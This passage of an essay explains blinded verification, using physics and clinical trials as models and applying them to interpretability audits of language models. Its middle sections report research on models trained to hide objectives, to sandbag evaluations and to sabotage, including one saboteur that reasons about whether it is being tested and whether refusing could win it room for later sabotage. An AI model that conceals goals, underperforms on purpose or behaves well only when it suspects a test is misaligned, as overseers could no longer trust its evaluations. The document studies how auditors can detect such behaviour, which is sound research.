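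Blinding can also delay the discovery of a fault, or of the signal itself. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burton Richter on his search for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had suggested that the decay happened less than about once in a million times, so Richter concentrated on reducing the background. Then physicists at CERN saw it about once in 10,000 times. When Richter looked in the right place, he found the decay in data that could have revealed it on the first day. His analysis was not formally blind, but hiding the signal region can lead to the same mistake.

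Blind analyses are also harder to design and take longer, and Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* adds that some scientists resent spending time on fake data. In the experiments that Klein and Roodman reviewed, the delay came only from analysts checking their work more carefully before unblinding, which is hard to count as a drawback.

### Who keeps the secret

*Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in psychology, points out that blinding needs at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to analyse them. The analysts must trust the party that blinds the data, the keeper, to record the secret correctly and hand it over on time, and outsiders must trust the keeper not to tell the analysts early. A discovery would have been good for Fermilab, which employed the keepers of the g-2 clock, but the keepers took no part in the analysis and so had little opportunity to influence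 it.

Encryption can reduce the need for trust. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment at an accelerator laboratory in Japan in which a program chose a random offset, encrypted it with a password and hid the display that would have revealed it. After the measurements, the team gave the encrypted file to someone outside the collaboration. The team needed both the file and the password to learn the offset, so it could not unblind without the outsider.

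In clinical trials, someone may have to act on unblinded results before the study ends, because investigators who don't know which patients received a drug may not notice that it is harming them. Many trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The committee sees the results for each treatment group during the trial and can recommend stopping it. In an interview with Stanford University (2015), MacCoun responded to the objection that blind analysis could endanger patients by saying that a monitoring team can see the real results while the analysts remain blind.

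The committee's job is much harder than guarding an envelope, because its members have to judge incomplete evidence and even a hint to the drug's manufacturer could bias the rest of the trial. So they usually agree in advance when to look at the data and what would lead them to intervene.

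## How can a study of model internals be blinded?

Interpretability researchers already run blind tests with planted signals, usually behaviours. One group trains a model to behave oddly and conceal it, and another group, which hasn't been told what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of humans. Blinded versions of experiments on activations, such as concept injection, seem to be rarer, although a program could do most of the blinding.

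### A secret objective

Several later games follow the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. Their model was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later audited again with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Marks and colleagues first trained it on documents about a fictional academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might notice that the model added chocolate to an omelette, but still had to work out why.

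Three of four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues used methods that included examining sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and making the model write the user's next message, where it might reveal something it had learned to hide in its own replies. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of about 19% to 99%. All the teams searched the same model, so the result is little evidence of how often blinded teams would find other secrets.

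Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one trained on data that lacked the fictional paper. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, which is useful but isn't the same as reading a secret from the activations.

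Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have replaced them with AI agents. The agents need blinding too, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that did not know about the original game. They also adjusted their AI grader until it agreed with two researchers on 22 reports, and froze it before grading all the runs. Even so, the agents apparently assumed that the fault came from later training and looked mostly there, which would explain why those that could search only the early training data did better than those that could search all of it.

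Outsiders can play a version of this game using an open copy built on Llama 3.3 70B. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this model never disclosed its hidden behaviour in a baseline test.

### Games with innocent models

The original game included no innocent models, so it could not measure how often auditors make false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed three benign models with two that were sandbagging, i.e. concealing an ability during tests. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people made the models, a blue team of the same size investigated them, and a referee enforced the rules. Blue team members had to report any secret they learned by accident, and a practice game helped find gaps in the barriers between the teams.

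The red team also had to prove that its signals were real, a sensible precaution given the mistakes in LIGO's planted signal. Each model with a planted signal had to score at least 10 percentage points below its demonstrated ability on at least one task. A model without one could score no more than five points below the model it came from.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every benign model. It was confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It identified the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Nobody had told the team its first score, so it remained blind throughout.

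Probes on the activations would have led to somewhat better answers in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. After unblinding, the researchers tried other methods, including SAEs, and some looked promising. They reported this work separately and warned that it was not strong evidence that the team could have won.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result in an easier game. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then identified all five models within two hours. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but its averages and overall summary did not show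 it.

Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five models correctly, or 1 in 10 if the guesser knew that three were saboteurs. The score alone is therefore weak evidence. The auditor's examples of open sabotage by each saboteur are much more convincing. This audit studied behaviour, not activations, but the same mixture of saboteurs and innocent models would also work in a study of activations.

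### Larger sets of planted behaviours

AI agents can play many more auditing games than people can. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and planted each in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to its behaviour.

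The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour, a fairly generous rule. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write varied opening passages for the target to continue, and did not use activations.

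Tools that read or alter activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the groups with tougher training against confession. In one case where tools helped, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with SAEs. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

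### Hiding the injection and the vector

Concept injection allows simpler forms of blinding. Each needs a key that records which items are real and which are decoys, and a keeper who takes no part in the analysis. The keeper can publish an encrypted copy of the key beforehand so that nobody can change it afterwards.

The keeper could hide whether an injection took place by using sham injections, in which the software goes through the same steps but adds nothing to the activations. Lindsey's introspection study included trials without an injection. Blinding would also keep graders from knowing which trials were which. A grader who knows that the concept was "bread" may accept a vague answer about baking. A better method is for the grader to write down whatever concept the answer names, or "none", and for a program to compare this with the key. The keeper could be an outsider whose program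 draws the order of trials and releases it only when the grades are final. This procedure exposes generous grading, and the sham trials reveal whether the model reports injections even when there are none.

Strong injections can make the text incoherent, so graders may guess which trials are real, as patients sometimes guess from side effects that they have received the drug. Researchers can measure this by asking the graders to guess. To test whether the model simply detects that something is odd, they also need a different sham, such as the strange prompt with no injection that Singh and colleagues used.

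The keeper could also hide which vector is real. Suppose the analysts receive 20 vectors of equal length, identified only by number, of which one represents honesty and the other 19 are random. Whoever prepared the vectors holds the key and stays out of the measurements. The analysts measure how each vector changes the model's answers, using the same strength and the same grader, and then name the one that most increases honesty. They would pick the right one by luck 5% of the time. This test exposes effects that any disturbance of the same size would produce, and it prevents the analysts from tuning the strength to suit the honesty vector.

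Random vectors are rather easy to beat, however. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. This is only 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000, so a random vector hardly moves the activations along any given direction the model uses. That may be why Lindsey's random vectors had to be so strong to have an effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their edit from "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. Vectors from unrelated edits would have been a stricter comparison. Decoys should therefore include vectors for other concepts, computed in the same way as the real one.

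### Matching ten labels to ten features

Labels need a different test, because a vague label can seem to fit almost any feature. The keeper gives the analyst the text that activates each of ten features, along with the ten labels in shuffled order. The analyst has to match each label to its feature. The keeper should be someone who neither wrote the labels nor chose the features.

An analyst who guesses has a one in ten chance of giving any particular feature its own label, so the average number of correct matches is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 1$. To find the chance of exactly $k$ matches, count the ways to choose the $k$ correct features and multiply by $D_{10-k}$, the number of ways to arrange the remaining labels so that all of them are wrong. Then divide by the number of possible arrangements:

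$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\frac{D_{10-k}}{10!} \approx \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

The approximation is very good for small $k$.

| Correct matches | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

An analyst therefore needs at least four correct matches to pass the usual 5% threshold. That still leaves six wrong, which would be a poor result for labels meant to support a safety claim. Repeating the test helps. The variance of the number of matches is also 1, so over ten separate sets a guesser would average 10 correct out of 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A score of 20 would be just over three standard deviations above chance.

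The choice of features matters at least as much as the score, because anyone can tell a feature for cake recipes from one for court citations. If the claim is that a feature represents deception, the other nine should represent similar things, such as fiction, sarcasm and honest mistakes. Adding a few labels that match none of the features would also stop the analyst from getting the last match by elimination.

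Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a related control. They planted three harmless habits in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. To estimate the score expected by chance, they also graded each model's results against the two habits it had not been given. Many results from the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, scored no better than this baseline.

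Shuffling exposes bad labels, but it can't show that a feature is important to the model. For example, Heap and colleagues found single-word features in random networks, and an accurate label for one of these would be very easy to match to its feature.

### Hiding which checkpoint is which

When a developer wants to show that a change in training removed a problem, analysts who know which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) came later will probably expect to find less of the problem in it. To hide the order, an outside keeper can assign each checkpoint a code, and an engineer who has no contact with the analysts can load the right weights. Some of the pairs that the analysts compare should be identical copies. The share of these pairs in which they report a difference is their false-positive rate.

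The analysts might recognise a checkpoint from its writing. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) offer a way to measure this risk in *How to train your model organism*. They showed an AI judge a few examples of reasoning from an original model and an altered one, then asked it to sort new examples on 100 questions. Accuracy near 50% means the judge can't tell the models apart. If accuracy is much higher, the analysts should receive only activations from fixed texts, although even these activations may contain clues.

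### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

A tool that finds planted behaviours might fail on natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves unusual traces in the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared altered models with the originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, describe a similar problem, in which training biased the activations towards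 a secret and made the secret unrealistically easy to extract.

The way a habit is planted can greatly affect how easily it is identified, even when the models show it equally often. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, and had a blinded AI investigator interpret the answers. The investigator identified the planted habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another altered model's replies. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces. However, when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in unrelated data, the habit became harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, with little change in the other four.

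Results on natural behaviour are discouraging. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to see what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 when they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help either.

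That comparison of planted and natural behaviour is confounded, because the task was different too. The agent had to predict cause and effect rather than find a secret, and it could already read the whole conversation. NLA explanations contained an explicit claim that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. To separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task, somebody would have to test planted and natural behaviours on the same task.

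*Pando* (2026), a benchmark of planted decision rules, offers a reply to the objection: if a tool fails in an easy, artificial setting, it is unlikely to succeed in a harder, real one. This is sensible, but it assumes that planting makes a behaviour easier to find. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method and found that the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Planting can evidently damage a model in a way that makes its behaviour harder to read. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the altered weights with the original ones,

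$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

and choosing $q$ between 0 and 1 so that the behaviour remains but the side effects shrink.

It may be better to run blinded tests of natural behaviour as well. The prompt edits of Karvonen and colleagues have measurable results, which a keeper can hide until the analysts have made their predictions. Natural faults with a known cause would also work. Anthropic traced the replies in Russian to mismatched training examples, and it could have asked an outside team to explain the replies before revealing those examples. That cause is now public, but developers presumably find new faults in most training runs.

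### The developer knows the answer

In the sabotage game, the people who trained the models and the person who audited them all worked at Anthropic, and the auditor was also an author of the paper. This arrangement is fine for a company that wants to learn whether its own audit works, but outsiders have to trust that nobody gave the auditor a hint and that the company did not limit the planted signals to ones it expected to catch.

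Injections are simple to blind. An outsider supplies a long list of concepts and a program that chooses among them at random, and the developer's engineers run the program but never speak to the graders. Trained behaviours are harder to hide, because whoever runs the training can read the data. An outsider could submit 20 sets of training data, some of them harmless, have the developer train a model on each, and then secretly choose five for the analysts. The developer would know all the possible answers but not which ones applied. Proposed "double-blind" evaluations in secure enclaves, hardware that hides data even from its operator, would go further, but the 20-set method needs only a neutral party to keep the choice secret and some extra computing.

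### The model may notice the test

A model that recognises an audit might behave well until the audit ends. One of Anthropic's saboteurs came close to doing this. When a supposed employee ordered it to release another model without permission, its private reasoning covered whether the request was a test and whether refusing might earn it more freedom to commit sabotage later. It looked up the employee's claimed authority, found that it didn't exist, and refused. The auditor still identified it as a saboteur, having found open sabotage by all three guilty models, but a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might have escaped detection.

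This objection applies only when the model acts during the test. Tests with shuffled labels or coded checkpoints can use activations recorded earlier from ordinary conversations, which the model cannot change later. In an injection experiment, sham trials use the same prompt as real ones, so any suspicion the prompt causes should affect both equally.

The injection itself could still make the model suspect it is being tested, and the two kinds of trial would then differ because of that suspicion. Researchers can check for this by measuring test awareness in both, but they should use a different tool from the one that produced the original finding. If an NLA provided both the finding and the evidence that the model had not noticed the test, a single fault in the NLA could make both wrong.

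## What has sharing clinical trial data with outsiders achieved?

Drug companies usually run the trials of their own products and keep the records, so for a long time doctors could read a company's conclusions but not check them. Since about 2011, some companies have let outsiders analyse the results for each patient. Researchers have measured how often outsiders get the data and how often reanalysis supports the published conclusions.

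### Two reviews of a bone-growth protein

Surgeons sometimes treat back pain by fusing two vertebrae, often with a graft of the patient's own bone. Medtronic, a medical device maker, sold rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow and can replace the graft. Researchers argued about its side effects, including a possible risk of cancer. In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to give its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*).

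YODA invited applications and chose two review teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. The teams agreed on a common set of questions, but each wrote its own protocol and filed it with YODA. Both received data on each of 2,091 patients in 17 trials, the trial protocols, Medtronic's internal reports, and 1,229 reports of side effects sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The teams had no contact with each other or with Medtronic, and a coordinator at YODA handled their questions. A Medtronic representative could comment on the drafts. No reviewer saw both reports before they came out together in June 2013.

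York combined all types of surgery, while Oregon analysed operations from the front of the spine separately from those from the back. The table gives their relative risks, with 95% confidence intervals. A relative risk of 1.14 means the outcome was 14% more common with rhBMP-2 than without it.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | From the front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24); from behind: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
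| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York therefore reported that rhBMP-2 improved fusion, and Oregon reported no consistent difference. But the estimates themselves are close, and Oregon's figure for surgery from behind is slightly higher than York's overall figure. Much of the disagreement comes from splitting the data, which widens the intervals. The standard way to combine estimates $r_i$ with standard errors $s_i$ (on a logarithmic scale) is

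$$\ln r = \frac{\sum_i \ln r_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

Applying this to Oregon's two fusion estimates gives 1.10, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.25. That closes most of the gap with York's estimate, and differences in the trials and methods presumably explain the rest. Both approaches are defensible, since York found no sign that the benefit depended on the type of surgery, while Oregon had reason to expect different side effects from different operations.

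Oregon's and York's cancer figures are nearly the same at 48 months. Oregon's alarming figure is for 24 months, a time point for which York reported no result. The cancers were few and of several unrelated types, and Oregon advised caution.

Neither team thought the protein did much for patients. York called the reduction in pain clinically insignificant, and Oregon saw no proven advantage over a bone graft. Low and colleagues, who included members of YODA and of both review teams, disagreed among themselves about how much the remaining differences mattered. Someone who read only York's review would not have known about the 24-month cancer figure, and someone who read only Oregon's might have concluded that the protein doesn't help bones fuse. But both teams relied almost entirely on Medtronic's records, so both reviews would miss any side effect that the trial doctors never wrote down.

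### A reversed conclusion

Medtronic cooperated with its reviewers, but GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was still defending the original paper on its trial, Study 329, when it gave outsiders data from the trial. GSK's predecessor, SmithKline Beecham, had given 275 adolescents with major depression either the antidepressant paroxetine, an older drug, imipramine, or a placebo. The 2001 paper described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective".

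*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that an FDA officer who reviewed the study in 2002 considered it a failed trial. That year, US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. The settlement led GSK to put its long internal reports on the trial online.

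*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial under an initiative that asks companies to correct misreported studies and publishes corrected versions itself if they don't. The reanalysis followed the company's own protocol, which named two main outcomes. One was the change in a depression score, for which the protocol set a 4-point difference from placebo as the minimum that would matter to patients. The score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. Neither main outcome differed significantly between the groups, nor did any secondary outcome in the protocol.

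The company had reported four significant outcomes, none of which appeared in any version of the protocol. Its internal report said they came from an analysis plan written about two months before unblinding. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan but never received any.

The team's results for the outcomes in the protocol matched those in the internal report, so the company's arithmetic was correct. Rerunning the analysis would have confirmed the numbers without correcting the misleading conclusion. The team needed the protocol to see that the company had changed the outcomes.

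With the side effects, the classification itself was at fault. The company had recorded most suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues went back to the doctors' original wording and reclassified every event without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injurious events according to each account.

| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
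|---|---|---|
| Published article | 5 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

The probability that chance alone would divide the cases at least this unevenly is about 0.21 for the article's figures and 0.02 for the reanalysis (Fisher's exact test). These probabilities are only a rough guide. Le Noury and colleagues avoided such tests for side effects because they knew of no valid way to interpret them, and they named three cases that other people might classify differently.

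### What the remote desktop cost

To check the company's list of side effects, the team needed the case report forms, the pages that doctors had filled in for each patient. GSK supplied about 77,000 pages with the patients' identities removed, but only through a remote desktop, which let the team view the pages on a computer it did not control. Two members of the team, Jureidini and Nardo (2014), complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* that they had to enter several passwords several times and could use only the software on the remote desktop. They could not print or download the forms, so they took notes by hand.

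In practice, only one person could do the reading. Reading all the forms at a minute a page would have taken about 1,280 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The team therefore read the forms of only 93 patients: 85 who had dropped out and eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms, with no obvious pattern.

Even this partial check found side effects missing from the company's list. The forms for the 31 paroxetine patients in the sample recorded 159 side effects, but the list included only 136. Nobody knows how many are missing for the 182 patients whose forms the team did not read. The sample can't provide an estimate, because the team deliberately chose patients who were likely to have had problems.

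In *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis*, Shannon (2014), the company's chief medical officer, was sorry about the difficulties and said GSK had built the system to help research. Protecting patients was a legitimate reason for restricting access, but it didn't justify making the readers work so slowly, because a better search tool or a second reader would have exposed nobody's identity.

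The team also had conflicts of interest. One member, David Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse company documents for a class action over the same trial. The team limited its own discretion by following the company's protocol and classifying events blind, and it published its code and detailed tables. Critics of an AI developer could do the same, and having to use the developer's original plan would leave them far fewer ways to manufacture a failure.

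GSK did not accept that the original article was misleading, and said it reflected the honest views of the researchers who signed it.

### Tamiflu and the full study reports

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an influenza drug made by Roche, partly because they hoped it would prevent serious complications. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, assessed the drug in 2006. Its evidence on complications came from a combined analysis of ten company-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

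When the reviewers began updating their work in 2009, Roche at first declined to provide the data behind that analysis, then sent a selection of files. The reviewers decided that their earlier evidence on complications might be unreliable. After The BMJ and Channel 4 News reported on the dispute, Roche agreed to publish summaries and give password-protected access to the full reports, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

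A full clinical study report is the detailed account of a trial that a company prepares for regulators, and it contains far more than a journal article. The report on the main phase of Study 329 is 528 pages long, with about 5,500 pages of appendices, not counting the case report forms. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues based their 2014 review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on such reports, including those for unpublished trials. It appeared eight years after the earlier review they had come to doubt.

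The new Cochrane review found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. A later Roche-funded analysis found a reduction of about one day in patients with confirmed influenza and no benefit in those who had something else. These results are compatible because Cochrane counted everyone who received the drug, while the Roche-funded analysis also examined infected patients separately. Cochrane's approach is useful to a doctor who hasn't tested the patient, but examining infected patients separately is a better way to find out whether the drug acts on influenza. Full access narrowed the argument to which patients to count, but didn't end it.

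### The schemes that followed

Companies and regulators have since set up standing arrangements so that outsiders don't have to negotiate each case from the beginning.

| Scheme | Who decides on a request | What outsiders receive | Where they can analyse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | YODA, mostly for trials by Johnson & Johnson | Data on each patient and study reports | Usually a secure online platform |
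| ClinicalStudyDataRequest | The trial's sponsor checks that the request qualifies, then an independent panel reviews it | Anonymised data on each patient | A secure online platform |
| Vivli | Depends on the company's rules; often an independent panel | Anonymised data on each patient and supporting documents | Vivli's secure platform, or the researcher's own computer with permission |
| European Medicines Agency, Policy 0070 | Nobody, because the agency publishes the documents | Redacted clinical reports, but no data on each patient | Anywhere |

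After the Medtronic project, YODA partnered with Johnson & Johnson in 2014. Johnson & Johnson's drug division, Janssen, uses YODA as its independent review panel, according to Tapia-Calle, Aguilar and colleagues in *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of Ad26.COV2.S*. Applicants need a defined analysis plan. YODA accepts projects that aim to confirm earlier research but refuses data for lawsuits or commercial purposes, according to YSPH-DSDE's guide for researchers, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020) reports that YODA had granted 117 requests by about 2020, leading to 26 manuscripts. YODA offered data from 389 trials then and now offers data from more than 500.

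ClinicalStudyDataRequest takes requests for data from several companies' trials, including GSK's. The sponsor's initial check can be a formality. Many of the refusals listed in *Did Not Meet Requirements* went to people who had not asked for data on individual patients, the only kind the site provides. By April 2024, after almost 11 years, the site listed 3,072 studies and had received 757 proposals.

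Vivli is much larger. On October 1, 2026, it listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors. It had received 2,233 requests, of which 1,054 (47%) had gained approval and 281 (13%) had not. Researchers had withdrawn 865 (39%). The categories overlap, probably because some researchers withdrew their requests after approval. The approved requests had led to 646 publications.

The rules vary between companies on Vivli. Bayer takes no part in the independent panel's decisions, according to the data statement in *Long-term clinical outcomes in patients with CIS treated with interferon beta-1b*. Roche also uses an independent panel. According to its statement in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*, access takes a few months on average, and the platform charges by the day after the first year. Companies can exclude whole topics in advance. Vivli's *Reasons for denial*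 lists a project on predicting how children and adolescents respond to antidepressants as outside Pfizer's sharing policy.

In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a drug. The agency had published over 100 reports when the scheme began, according to Citeline's *It's Started*. Companies can ask the agency to black out confidential business information, but the law firm Covington & Burling notes that they must justify each redaction. The agency suspended publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move to the Netherlands. It has since resumed in stages, with plans to include more kinds of application from April 2025. A second phase of the policy would release data on each patient, but in 2022 the agency still had no date for it.

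### How often outsiders get the data

Researchers tested these promises by choosing trials systematically and asking for the data. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) requested data from 37 trials published in two journals that require sharing. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) requested data from 62 of the main trials behind recent European drug approvals. Naudet also led a study of 62 trials listed on the three data-sharing platforms, which Vivli's website describes under the title *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*.

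| Source of the trials | Trials requested | Trials reanalysed | Main results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two journals that require sharing | 37 | 17 | 14 |
| European drug approvals | 62 | 10 | 10 |
| Three data-sharing platforms | 62 | 21 | 18 |

In total, the researchers reanalysed 48 of 161 trials and reproduced 42 of them. Two of the three failures in the first row were errors that did not change the conclusion, and in the third case the article did not explain its methods well enough. A second statistician still needs to check the three failures in the last row. Getting the data is the bigger problem for outsiders, since they can usually reproduce the main result once they have it.

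Most of the journal trials had no industry funding. When data were shared, the median wait was four days for the journal trials and 253 days for the approved drugs. Siebert and colleagues never received data for 52 of the 62 trials, and 40 of those 52 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy. The most common reason for not sharing was that an extension of the study was still running. Some companies said the request lacked scientific merit, although a journal had already reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results whatever they were.

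Permission to use trial data does not guarantee access to it. Siebert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the platform study had agreement for 90% of its trials. When Naudet withdrew the study's data requests in early 2024, the team had reanalysed only a third of the trials: all six from YODA, 15 of 33 from Vivli and none of 22 from ClinicalStudyDataRequest. Naudet blamed slow peer review and delays in signing contracts, particularly during the pandemic.

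Trials whose owners share data may not be typical. For approved drugs, the true rate of reproducible results could be anywhere from 16% to 100%, depending on how many of the 52 missing trials were sound. The reanalysts also checked only the main outcomes. In Study 329, the main outcomes matched the company's own report, but much of the harm was in the list of side effects.

An earlier survey, *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014), found more disagreement. Of the 37 published reanalyses it identified, 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients to treat. Only five of the 37 were by entirely independent authors. The two kinds of survey probably got different results because they chose trials differently. People tend to reanalyse a trial when they already suspect a problem or have a new method to try, and journals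 may prefer reversals to confirmations. The 35% therefore can't be taken as the error rate for trials in general. Similarly, published disputes about interpretability findings are weak evidence of how many findings are wrong. Estimating that would require checking a random sample.

Few people use the platforms to check earlier results. Siebert and colleagues identified 88 publications based on platform data, and only three were reanalyses. One was *Restoring Study 329*. Another suggested that the TORCH lung-disease trial had overestimated the benefit of treatment, and the third confirmed the original result. Most researchers want to answer a new question, which helps their careers more than confirming somebody else's answer. Data owners may also resist. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trial researchers would share data for a meta-analysis, which combines several trials,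 but only 73% would for a reanalysis.

### What carries over to AI models

YODA's work for Medtronic is the best model for an AI developer, mainly because YODA commissioned the reviews instead of waiting for volunteers. It also acted as an intermediary between Medtronic and the review teams. It chose the teams, passed on their questions and made sure that both reviews were published whatever they concluded. An intermediary for interpretability could do all this without holding the model's weights. It could also keep the key to a blinded experiment and stop the teams from seeing each other's results. It would need a budget, and the developer could contribute as long as it had no say in who received the money.

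An independent panel, not the developer, should decide on requests, with a deadline for access as well as for approval. A developer that can reject a check for lack of scientific merit can use that reason to reject checks it fears, and outsiders can't tell when it does. The deadline matters more for AI than for drugs. Paroxetine and Tamiflu were still on sale when the reanalyses appeared, but if a check took 253 days to begin, the developer might already have replaced the model.

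Study 329 also suggests that outsiders should ask for more than the published numbers and the code that produced them. Reviewers needed the original plan, to see which outcomes the company had added, and the raw records, to see what it had left out or mislabelled. For concept injection, this would mean the original plan, the results at every layer and strength the researchers tried, and the model's full, ungraded answers. Drug companies have such records partly because regulators require them. An AI developer might not keep the failed runs unless somebody asked in advance.

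The way outsiders view the material also affects how much they can check. Research interfaces to AI models could protect the weights but, like GSK's remote desktop, let reviewers check only a third of the evidence. AI has one advantage, because experiments on artificial prompts involve no patients whose privacy needs protecting. Anonymisation damaged some of the trial data that Siebert and colleagues received. In two diabetes trials, for instance, the company had deleted the patients' body weights, so the team could not check the claims about weight loss.

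The biggest difference between trial data and an AI model is that the data are a fixed record. York and Oregon could analyse the cancer cases in different ways, but they could not give the protein to another thousand patients to find out whether the excess at 24 months was real. Nor could anyone ask the adolescents in Study 329 a question that their doctors had forgotten to ask. Outsiders who disagree about a model can run another experiment on it, unless the developer shares only a file of recorded activations.

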